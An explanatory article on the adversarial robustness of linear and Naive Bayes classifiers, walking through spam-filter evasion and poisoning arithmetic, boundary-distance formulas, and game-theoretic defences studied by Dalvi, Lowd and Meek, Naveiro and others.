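# Adversarial robustness of simple linear and probabilistic classifiers such as Naive Bayes

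## How linear and Naive Bayes classifiers decide, and what an attacker can change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input such as the presence of a word or the brightness of a pixel, and it learns from examples labeled with the correct class. A linear classifier, one of the oldest and simplest kinds, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies these probabilities together, treating the features as independent of one another within a class.

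Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays accurate when someone alters its inputs or training data to cause mistakes. Spam filtering is the standard example, since a sender whose message is marked as spam can reword it and try again. In a simple classifier, each feature contributes separately to the total score, so an attacker who knows the contributions can calculate which features to change. A defender can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much change it would take to alter a given decision.

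### From probabilities to a weighted sum

Take the two classes spam and legitimate, and a message with features x₁ to xₙ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the message is spam is proportional to P(spam), the share of spam in all mail, times the probability that a spam message would have exactly these features. That second quantity is hard to estimate. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, far more than any training set can cover. Naive Bayes replaces it with the product of the separate probabilities P(xᵢ | spam), each of which needs only a count. Dividing the result for spam by the result for legitimate mail, and taking the logarithm, turns the product into a sum called the log-odds:

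score(x) = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

A positive score means spam. Zero means even odds, and a score of 2.3 means odds of about ten to one. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025) point out in *Discriminative classification with generative features* that every term in this sum has a fixed weight of one, so training does not adjust how much one feature's evidence counts relative to another's.

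Training consists of counting words and then smoothing the counts. Without smoothing, a word that never occurred in the spam examples would have an estimated probability of zero in spam, which would make the whole product for spam zero. Any message containing that word would then pass as legitimate. Smoothing prevents this by adding a small number of imaginary occurrences to every count. It also limits how much any one word can help an attacker.

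With yes/no features the score is a linear function. Write pᵢ for the probability of word i in spam and qᵢ for its probability in legitimate mail, and let xᵢ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. A present word contributes ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). An absent word contributes ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]. The weight of the word is the difference between these two contributions, and everything that remains goes into a constant, the bias b:

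wᵢ = ln [pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))]

b = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ ln [(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ)]

score(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) prove in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* that each Naive Bayes model of this kind corresponds to exactly one set of weights, while infinitely many such models share any given set. The weights and bias determine every decision, so an attacker doesn't need the underlying probabilities.

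### A filter with five words

Suppose a filter has a vocabulary of five words and equal prior probabilities for spam and legitimate mail, so the first term of the score is zero.

| Word | Probability in spam | Probability in legitimate mail | Contribution if present | Contribution if absent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.40 | 0.05 | +2.08 | −0.46 | +2.54 |
| offer | 0.30 | 0.06 | +1.61 | −0.29 | +1.90 |
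| meeting | 0.02 | 0.20 | −2.30 | +0.20 | −2.51 |
| report | 0.05 | 0.15 | −1.10 | +0.11 | −1.21 |
| thanks | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | +0.18 | −1.10 |

The bias is −0.26. A message that contains "free" and "offer" but none of the other words scores 4.19 (scores here are computed from unrounded values), which means odds of about 66 to 1 for spam. The three absent words add about 0.5 to that score because their absence is mild evidence of spam.

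If the sender adds "meeting", the score falls by the word's full weight, 2.51, to 1.68. Adding "report" lowers it to 0.47, and adding "thanks" lowers it to −0.63. The filter now puts the probability of spam at about 35% and lets the message through, even though it still contains "free" and "offer". The sender needs all three added words, because any two would leave the score above zero.

If the sender can also delete words, two changes suffice. Replacing "free" with "meeting" gives a score of −0.86, and deleting both "free" and "offer" gives −0.26. Either way, the sender can list the permitted changes, sort them by how much each lowers the score, and apply them from the largest reduction down until the sign flips. This finds the smallest number of changes, which is the best solution if all changes are equally acceptable to the sender. If some harm the message more than others, as when deleting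 "free" spoils the sales pitch, finding the least harmful set of changes is a harder search.

### Other routes to the same form

Like Naive Bayes, logistic regression scores a message with a weighted sum, but it does not model how messages arise. It converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and training looks for the weights that make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. Spam researchers often call it a maximum entropy, or maxent, filter. Sutton and McCallum (2010) explain in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* that, for discrete features, logistic regression and Naive Bayes can draw exactly the same boundaries. Training maximises the joint probability of the features and labels in Naive Bayes, but only the probability of the labels given the features in logistic regression.

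That difference affects how much data each one needs. Terner and colleagues summarise Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan's finding that Naive Bayes gets close to its own best error rate with fewer examples, but logistic regression tends to reach a lower error once examples are plentiful.

The linear support vector machine, or linear SVM, looks for weights that leave a wide gap between the classes. With labels y of +1 and −1, it minimises

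½‖w‖₂² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y·score(x))

where the sum runs over the training examples. The second part penalises any example whose score falls short of 1 on the correct side. The first part keeps the weights small, which widens the gap, and the constant C sets the exchange rate between the two.

In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) find that the boundary equations of Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear SVM have the same form. They trace the weaker accuracy of Naive Bayes to how it chooses the weights. The sort-and-take attack on the five-word filter therefore works the same way against all three methods, and only the number of changes it needs varies.

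Multinomial Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs instead of recording only whether it occurs. It adds a word's weight once per occurrence, and an absent word contributes nothing. An attacker can therefore write "meeting" three times to get three times the effect, which would not work against a yes/no filter.

Features that take continuous values can break the linear form. Gaussian Naive Bayes assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. The contribution of a feature is then

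ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (x − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (x − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²)

In Gaussian Naive Bayes, the coefficient of x² in a feature's contribution to the log-odds of class 1 over class 0 is ½(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²). If the two classes have the same variance σ², this coefficient is zero and the contribution is linear in x, with slope (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²; otherwise, the decision boundary is curved.

Suppose a single Gaussian feature x has mean 0 in both classes, with standard deviation 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and the classes are equally common. The score is 0.375x² − 0.693, so the classifier chooses class 1 when x is below about −1.36 or above about 1.36. Raising the feature therefore helps the attacker at some values and hurts at others, so the attacker can no longer rely on a fixed ranking of weights. With several features, the score is still a sum of separate contributions, so the attacker can examine each feature on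 its own.

### Evidence counted twice

The independence assumption is false for most real data. Words in a message come in phrases, and readings from neighbouring sensors rise and fall together. Naive Bayes still adds each feature's evidence in full, even when it overlaps with evidence from other features.

In the extreme case, one feature is an exact copy of another. Naive Bayes then squares that feature's probability in the product, giving it twice the influence of the others. Langley and Sage (1994) show the effect in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* with a small example, in which an input belongs to class A if at least two of three yes/no features are present, and to class B otherwise. Naive Bayes learns this rule perfectly, but if a copy of one feature is added, it misclassifies one of the eight possible inputs however much training data it gets.

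If all eight inputs are equally common, each feature contributes +ln 3 when present and −ln 3 when absent. Once the first feature counts double, an input with only that feature scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 in units of ln 3, and an input with only the other two scores −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. The first input belongs to B and the second to A, but the classifier can no longer separate them.

Rennie and colleagues give the example of "San Francisco". Its two words nearly always appear together, so each mention of the city adds two weights, while each mention of "Boston" adds one. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times therefore goes to the San Francisco class, by six weights to five. The distortion can be large in practice. Rennie and colleagues looked for the best threshold for recognising stories about barley in a collection of Reuters news stories. Counting the training documents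 suggested a threshold term of −5.43, but −94.6 gave fewer errors, and they think the independence assumption is the likely reason.

If every feature has a copy and the classes are equally common, all scores double and no decision changes, but the classifier becomes overconfident. The message that scored 4.19 would score 8.37, and its odds would rise from 66 to 1 to more than 4,000 to 1. Decisions start to change when only some features have copies, and this helps the attacker.

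Suppose the five-word filter also records word stems, so that "meeting" always triggers a second feature, "meet", with the same probabilities. The original spam message now scores 4.39, because two absent features each add 0.20. Adding the word "meeting" subtracts 2.51 twice and brings the score to −0.62, so one added word gets the message past the filter, where previously it took three. If the filter counted the pair as one feature, the score would be 1.68 and the message would stay in the spam folder.

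An attacker therefore benefits from finding features of legitimate mail that occur together, since one edit can add them all. Logistic regression is less prone to this error. Because the two features always appear together in the training data, only the sum of their weights matters during training, and that sum can settle at the weight one feature would get alone.

*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often repetition changes the answers of software that diagnoses tissue from microscope slides. In this software, a model describes many views of the same slide in words, and a rule combines the descriptions into an answer. The researchers copied one description 16 times, which adds no information. With Naive Bayes as the combining rule, this changed 59.4% of the answers in a task with 30 cancer types, 30.7% in a task with 20 organs and 48.6% in a task with six tumour grades.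 With their own rule, which counts all the views of a slide together as one observation, it changed 8.9%, 5.8% and 6.1%. The experiment did not involve an attacker, and 16 copies is a lot, but copying is about the easiest change that someone who controls part of an input can make.

### The distance to the boundary

Counting the changed features is a suitable way to measure an attack on text, where the features are words. Pixels and sensor readings can change by any amount, so the natural measure for them is the distance from the input to the boundary where the score is zero. The score is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. Adding a change r to the input changes the score by w·r, so an attacker reaches the boundary when w·r = −score(x). The smallest such r depends on how we measure its size.

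The L2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is the ordinary length of the change r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds |w·r| by ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so no change shorter than |score(x)|/‖w‖₂ can reach the boundary. A change parallel to the weight vector and directed toward the boundary reaches it at exactly that length.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. If no feature moves by more than ε, the score moves by at most ε times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. Moving every feature by the full ε, each in the direction that its weight dictates, achieves this maximum. Hence:

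L2 distance = |score(x)| / ‖w‖₂

L-infinity distance = |score(x)| / ‖w‖₁

Suppose a classifier with two features computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.5, so the input (2, 1) scores 3.5. The L2 norm of the weights is 5, so the L2 distance to the decision boundary is 3.5/5 = 0.7, and the shortest change that reaches it is (−0.42, +0.56). The L1 norm of the weights is 7, so the L-infinity distance is 3.5/7 = 0.5, and the change is (−0.5, +0.5). Both new points score exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction flips the label.

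The gap between the two measures widens as the number of features grows. With 900 features, each of weight 1, and a score of 30, the L2 distance is 1 but the L-infinity distance is only 0.033. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up because they all push the score in the same direction. Zhao (2026) uses this calculation in *From Approximation to Emergence* to explain why inputs with many features are so easy to attack. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks, applies the same step to a network's gradient.

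For yes/no features, the corresponding formula divides the score by the largest single weight. For the five-word filter, this is 4.19/2.54 = 1.65, so an attacker needs at least two changes, which agrees with the two-change disguises above.

These distances are exact because a linear classifier's weights are the same at the input and at the boundary. A deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient of its score, which takes the place of the weights, changes with the input. Dividing the score by the norm of the gradient gives the distance to the boundary of a linear approximation at the input, and the network's real boundary may curve away from that one.

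*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes the linear step, takes it, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. The resulting changes to the input are small, but they are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

The accuracy of the flat approximation depends on the network. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that the decision boundaries of image networks curve little near typical inputs, so the approximation is often good over short distances. ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and a lemma in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the exact condition under which the linear formula holds for them. The decision boundary must be no further from the input than the edge of the piece that contains the input. Otherwise, the distance to that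 edge is only a lower bound on the change an attacker needs.

### The terms for attacks

An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it, for example by adding "meeting" to a spam message. A poisoning attack inserts or alters training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Suppose the five-word filter learned from 1,000 spam messages, 20 of which contained "meeting". If an attacker adds 225 messages containing that word to the spam training data, the word becomes as common in spam as in legitimate mail, at 20%, and its weight drops from −2.51 to zero. Legitimate mail about meetings then loses its strongest evidence of being legitimate and is more likely to be marked as spam.

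In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The distinction hardly matters for a linear classifier that reports its scores. An attacker can find the bias of the five-word filter by submitting an empty message, and the weights by submitting each of the five words on its own. The attacker learns much less per message if the classifier returns only a label.

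The perturbation budget is the limit on how much the attacker may change an input. It may be a number of features or the size of the change in some norm, and a claim of robustness means little unless it states the budget. Robust error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong when the attacker changes each one in the worst way the budget allows. It is never lower than ordinary error, which is the robust error at a budget of zero.

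For a linear classifier, the distance formula gives the robust error directly. Suppose four of five test inputs lie on the correct side of the boundary, at distances 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the fifth lies on the wrong side. The ordinary error is 20%. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can also push the inputs at 0.4 and 0.2 across the boundary, so the robust error is 60%.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a given prediction. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derive certificates for linear classifiers from the same two distances, which requires computing one score and one norm. For nonlinear classifiers, the paper gives only a bound, based on the fastest rate at which the output can change over all inputs. This bound does not overstate robustness, but it may certify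 a much smaller change than the classifier can withstand.

Adversarial training tries to improve robustness by training on inputs altered in the worst way the attacker is allowed to alter them. In a linear classifier, the signs and sizes of the weights determine the worst change, so it can be computed directly. Training a deep network this way requires a search for each example, and the search may miss the worst change.

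## A Naive Bayes spam filter against an attacker who knows it completely

By 2004 Naive Bayes was the standard method for filtering spam, and spammers had learned to beat it by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Filter makers changed their filters by hand to counter each trick. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to automate this by treating spam filtering as a game between a filter's operator and a spammer, and working out the best move for each. The spammer in their game is a white-box attacker, who knows every probability in the filter and its threshold.

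### The classification game

In the experiments, the operator gets a payoff of 1 for each message the filter sorts correctly and loses 1 for each spam it delivers. The operator loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message the filter blocks, because losing a real message is much worse for the user than seeing one more advertisement. The spammer can't alter legitimate mail. It gains 20 for each spam that gets through and loses some amount for every change it makes, so disguising a message isn't worthwhile if the changes lose it more than 20 in total.

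The operator's payoffs set the threshold. With a penalty of 10, delivering a legitimate message instead of blocking it is worth 1 + 10 = 11, and blocking a spam instead of delivering it is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Blocking is therefore the better choice only when the odds of spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5 to 1, which is a log-odds score of 1.70. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed 500 to 1. Dalvi and colleagues call the distance between a message's score and this threshold the gap, which the spammer must close to get a spam delivered.

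The usual way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This is rarely practical here because the number of possible filters is enormous. Even a vocabulary of five words gives 32 possible messages and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to label them. Dalvi and colleagues instead let the two sides take turns. The operator starts with an ordinary Naive Bayes filter, the spammer responds optimally to it, and the operator then responds optimally to the spammer.

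### The cheapest disguise

The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that cancels the gap, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. For yes/no features, let cᵢ be the cost of changing feature i, rᵢ the amount by which the change lowers the score, and dᵢ a variable that is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

minimise Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, subject to Σᵢ rᵢdᵢ ≥ gap

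This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable set of items to carry. The spammer instead has to reach a fixed target at the lowest cost. Both problems are hard because the best set may leave out items that look best individually.

The five-word filter shows this. A message that contains only "free" scores 2.28, which is also its gap because the threshold is zero. Suppose the spammer can only add words, and that "meeting" costs 20, "report" costs 10 and "thanks" costs 9. "Meeting" lowers the score most, by 2.51, and also gives the largest reduction per unit of cost. It closes the gap alone. But "report" and "thanks" together lower the score by 2.31, which is also enough, at a total cost of 19 instead of 20.

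Trying every combination would find this answer, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra word. Dynamic programming avoids most of that work by solving smaller versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. The spammer rounds all scores to whole units, say hundredths, so the gap is 228 and "meeting", "report" and "thanks" are worth 251, 121 and 110. The method then takes the words one at a time and finds the cheapest way to cover each possible gap with the words considered so far. When it reaches "thanks", the cheapest way to cover 228 without that word is "meeting", at 20. With "thanks", 118 units remain, and the cheapest way to cover them is "report", for a total of 9 + 10 = 19.

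The running time grows with the gap, measured in rounded units, multiplied by the total number of values that the features can take. Finer rounding gives a more exact answer but takes longer. The spammer can also rule out some hopeless cases with a quick test. A delivered spam is worth 20, so if 20 times the best reduction per unit of cost is less than the gap, any disguise that gets past the filter would cost more than the delivered spam is worth.

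If every added word carries the same penalty, the best disguise adds the fewest words, so the spammer can go back to the sort-and-take attack, starting with the words that lower the score most.

### A filter that expects disguises

The operator's reply starts from the fact that the attack changes only one quantity in the filter's calculation. Legitimate mail stays as it was, and so does the share of spam in all mail. What changes is how often each possible message turns up as spam. If the operator can work out which disguise the spammer would choose for each original, the new probability of receiving message x′ as spam is

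P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum runs over every original x that the spammer would send out as x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unaltered. The adversary-aware filter puts this quantity in place of the ordinary Naive Bayes probability.

In the five-word filter example, about 23.5% of spam contains "free" and no other word in the vocabulary. If every word is equally hard to add, the spammer's easiest way to disguise these messages is to add "meeting". Messages with exactly those two words make up 0.48% of undisguised spam and 0.60% of legitimate mail, so the ordinary filter calculates the odds of spam as 0.8 to 1 and delivers them. Once the spammer starts using disguises, such messages make up 23.9% of spam. The odds rise to 40 to 1, and the adversary-aware filter blocks them.

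Most legitimate mail escapes this suspicion. Every change in a cheapest disguise is necessary, so undoing any one of them must push the score back over the threshold. A message that would stay below the threshold whichever single feature was changed can't be one. Dalvi and colleagues also prove that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some spam, it is also the cheapest disguise for a version that already contains some of the changes. The filter can therefore begin its search for originals with messages that differ from x′ in one feature. In the experiments, adding up the probabilities of those alone worked well, and classifying a message took less than 5 milliseconds on average.

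However, the formula can let undisguised spam through. The ordinary filter gives odds of nearly 10 to 1 that a message containing only "free" is spam. But a spammer who follows the model would have added "meeting" before sending it, so the adversary-aware filter gives the message zero probability of being spam and delivers it.

### Results on the Ling-Spam collection

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a public collection from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. They split it into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. In the main scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 words, with a penalty of 1 per word. In another, the penalty was 0.1 per added character, which allowed 200 characters. In a third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings,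 again with a penalty of 1 per word. The results below are for the lowest filter penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

| Changes the spammer may make | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by ordinary filter | Legitimate mail blocked by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested | 2 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
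| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the adversary-aware filter recovered nearly all of the loss. It could hardly have missed fewer than about 94 spam messages, because that many already looked legitimate to the ordinary filter. The spammer had no reason to change them, so there was no disguise to detect. Substituting synonyms was a weaker attack, because few words have a synonym that looks innocent to the filter, but the adversary-aware filter recovered less of the loss. It still missed 34% of the spam, compared with 20% before any attack.

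Raising the penalty for blocked legitimate mail to 1,000 made both filters less likely to block mail. The ordinary filter then missed 165 spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 164.

The adversary-aware filter also blocked less legitimate mail than the ordinary filter did. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like obvious spam is probably legitimate. The same reasoning lets the undisguised "free" message through, but it did no harm in the experiment because the simulated spammer always behaved as the filter's formula predicted. The 93 misses therefore measure how well the defence works when its model of the spammer is exactly right.

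### Why the repeated game oscillated

A real spammer would notice the new filter and adapt. Dalvi and colleagues studied this by running the game for many rounds. After each round, the spammer trained a Naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and planned the next disguises against that model. The operator then built a new adversary-aware filter on the same model. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain Naive Bayes in every round, but the operator's average payoff kept switching between two values instead of settling.

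The choice of words caused this. Suppose "meeting" is strong evidence of legitimate mail in the first round. Spammers add it to their messages, so it becomes common in spam and is no longer evidence of legitimate mail in the next model. Spammers then drop it and turn to other words. "Meeting" becomes rare in spam again, so it is evidence of legitimate mail in the following model, and the cycle starts over. A filter trained only on the latest round would always be tuned to words that spammers had just abandoned.

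### When neither side knows the other's costs

The single-round results rest on two strong assumptions. Each side knows all of the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer plans against the ordinary filter without expecting a defence. Dalvi and colleagues concede that the first assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, though they think each side could roughly guess the other's costs and payoffs.

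Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call it "unrealistic" that an attacker would know the filter perfectly, since real attackers have to learn about it by observation and experiment. The attack depends less on perfect knowledge than this suggests, because their experiments show that a spammer can get close to the least burdensome disguise just by sending test messages. The assumption about the operator's knowledge is harder to defend. The adversary-aware filter needs to know which changes the spammer finds burdensome and how much a delivered message is worth to the spammer, and an operator can't find this out by sending test messages.

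Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, propose a way to do without this knowledge. Their method comes from adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory for advising one side of a conflict while treating the other side's choices as uncertain events. The operator gives a probability distribution, rather than a single value, for each of the spammer's gains, costs and expectations. A computer draws values from these distributions and works out what a spammer with those values would do, repeating this 1,000 times in the experiments. If the simulated spammer turns original x into message x′ in 600 of 1,000 draws, that original gets a weight of 0.6 in the sum for x′. In the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, every weight is either 0 or 1.

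Weights between 0 and 1 can stop undisguised spam from getting through. Suppose the operator of the five-word filter thinks that a spammer with a "free" message adds "meeting" 60% of the time, sends it unaltered 20% of the time, and does something else the other 20%. The odds of being spam are then 24 to 1 for the disguised message and about 2 to 1 for the undisguised one, so with a threshold of zero, the filter blocks both.

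Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, using 54 words as features. When the spammer could add one word, ordinary Naive Bayes classified 76.1% of the mail correctly and missed half of the spam. The new filter classified 91.9% of the mail correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam. They then let the spammer add two words and tested a faster version of the method, which considers only a sample of the possible originals, on three collections.

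| Collection | Accuracy of Naive Bayes | Accuracy of the new filter | Spam missed by Naive Bayes | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

On Ling-Spam, two words were enough to get every spam message past Naive Bayes. The new filter missed far less spam there than the 19% missed by the adversary-aware filter in the 2004 experiment, but it blocked 3.9% of legitimate mail, whereas the 2004 filter blocked none. The spammer had a different budget in each experiment, so these figures don't show which defence is better.

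These results still favour the defence, because in the Spambase experiment with one added word, the simulated spammer's gains and costs lay at the centre of the operator's distributions, and the distributions for the gains were very narrow. In a separate, more informative test, the researchers gave the spammer wrong or unexpected beliefs about which messages the filter would block, and compared their method with a version that assumed the operator knew those beliefs exactly. When the spammer behaved as expected, the two did about equally well, though allowing for too much uncertainty made the researchers' method worse. When the spammer's beliefs strayed further from what the operator expected, the version that assumed exact knowledge lost more accuracy than the researchers' method. Their method's accuracy stayed above 87% even when the errors in the spammer's beliefs followed a different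 distribution from the one the operator assumed.

The operator still has to choose the distributions, and the hardest to choose is the one for what the spammer thinks the filter will do. That depends on what the spammer thinks the operator thinks, and so on indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues stop after the first step and centre the distribution on the filter's own estimate of the probability that a message is spam. The method is slow because it runs a simulation for every possible original message. Sampling half of the originals roughly halved the typical running time, and accuracy on Spambase with one added word fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%.

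The original method works only with two classes and with generative classifiers such as Naive Bayes, which model how the inputs of each class arise. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extends it to other classifiers by sampling likely original versions of each received input and averaging the classifier's predictions over them. The paper shows the need for such a defence with a linear classifier that uses 76 yes/no features to sort programs into harmless software and three kinds of malware. The classifier's accuracy fell from 69% on unaltered programs to 53% when the attacker could change one feature and 42% when the attacker could change four.

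### Filters for spammers who expect the defence

Modelling uncertainty about costs doesn't fully answer the other objection, that a spammer may plan against the improved filter. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that Dalvi and colleagues worked out only the first two moves of the game. Li and Vorobeychik study a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds with full knowledge of it. The operator chooses the weights of a linear filter and publishes it, anticipating that every spammer will find the best disguise against it.

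For yes/no features they can solve this game exactly, but only with dozens of features. Their faster method trains a filter, computes the best disguise for each spam message, adds the disguises to the training data as spam, and repeats until no new disguises appear. This usually took 5 to 20 rounds and worked with thousands of features. At the end, the training data contain every spammer's best response to the final filter, so the training loss is at least the loss those responses would cause on the training messages. This guarantee fails if real spammers find better disguises than the program did. Because the method keeps the original spam and all earlier disguises in the training data, it also avoids the forgetting that made the 2004 game cycle.

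The game can also reach an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) gives the example of a detector that flags infected computers by the number of emails they send per day. The spammer can avoid detection by sending fewer emails, but earns less with each reduction. The operator can lower the limit, but will eventually flag too many healthy computers. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest choosing features by how well they work at equilibrium, because a feature that separates the classes well at first may be useless once attackers have adapted.

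In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) study a game in which the filter operator and the sender move at the same time, and derive conditions under which exactly one Nash equilibrium exists. They use this result to build versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine for spam filtering. Their proof that an equilibrium exists requires smooth, convex cost functions and a continuous range of possible changes, so it doesn't cover a spammer who can only add or leave out whole words. Both of these equilibrium models also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, the assumption that adversarial risk analysis was designed to remove.

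The best defence can depend on how much the attacker knows. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses classifiers that may decline to decide on some inputs. Declining near the decision boundary, where disguised inputs end up, is the best policy against an attacker who already knows the classifier. It is the worst policy against one who is still learning where the boundary lies, because every refusal shows that the boundary is close and lets the attacker find it by binary search.

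## Hotmail's filters against attackers who guess or send test messages

The spammer in the 2004 game knew every number in the filter, but a real spammer usually has to guess which words look innocent, or send test messages and see which ones arrive. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well both approaches work against filters trained on mail from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. A good-word attack adds good words, meaning words typical of legitimate mail, to a spam message without removing anything. Most later research on evading spam filters has concentrated on this attack, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025).

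### Two filters trained on the same mail

Hotmail users volunteered to label some of their incoming messages as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained a Naive Bayes filter and a maxent filter on 500,000 of these messages, all from before May 2004, and tested both on 10,000 that other users received in the first eight days of May. Both filters used the same features, which were the words in the subject line and body and various properties of the header. Just under 290,000 of these features occurred at least ten times in the training messages.

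Any filter can block more spam if its operator lets it block more legitimate mail too. To compare Naive Bayes and maxent fairly, Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate messages. At that rate, maxent missed 31% fewer spam messages than Naive Bayes. Few users would tolerate a 10% rate, but part of it reflects labeling mistakes by the volunteers, and a 5% rate made the filters easier to evade.

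The raw weights of the two filters are on different scales, so Lowd and Meek rescaled them to put the blocked spam message with the median score a distance of 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding a list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of all blocked spam through.

### Guessing which words look innocent

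Lowd and Meek call an attack passive if the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. The crudest version, adding random words from a dictionary, backfired. Adding about 132 random words raised a message's Naive Bayes spam score by as much as the reduction required for the median blocked spam to get past the filter. Most email was already spam by then, and much of that spam contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

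Common English words did better, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses came from ranking words by how much more often they occurred in published English text than in spam. Spammers can easily collect spam, and they can use the English text as a substitute for other people's legitimate mail. With Reuters news stories from 1987 as the English text, 112 words were enough against Naive Bayes, but maxent required 735. With messages from USENET, an early system of online discussion groups, Naive Bayes required 257 words and maxent only 149. Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from the typical weight of the words on each list, without sending any disguised messages.

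Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat by guessing, because it sets its weights in nearly the same way that a guessing spammer ranks words. A spammer who ranked words using the filter's training mail and settings could recover its weights exactly.

Attacks on other filters had mixed results. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls his 2004 test in which random words got only 0.04% of the modified spam past POPFile, a working Naive Bayes filter. He also reviews a 2004 experiment in which Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past the filter SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones, but failed with another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that Wittel and Wu's test messages had almost no header information, which most filters rely on heavily.

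An attacker can get past a filter that counts repeated words by repeating a single common word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a message that POPFile scored as spam with odds of about 5,800 to 1 and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In that user's mail, "one" was only slightly more typical of legitimate messages, so each occurrence multiplied the odds of legitimacy by 1.15. The message got through, and by the same arithmetic 61 repetitions would have been enough. Capping the number of times a word counts in one message prevents this attack, and it doesn't work on filters with yes/no features, such as the Hotmail ones.

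The Hotmail filters had a different weakness. Each filter served all users, so one list of good words worked on everyone's mail. Graham-Cumming quotes Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filters, as arguing in 2002 that the best good words in a personal filter are the names of the user's friends and words from the user's work, which a spammer can't guess.

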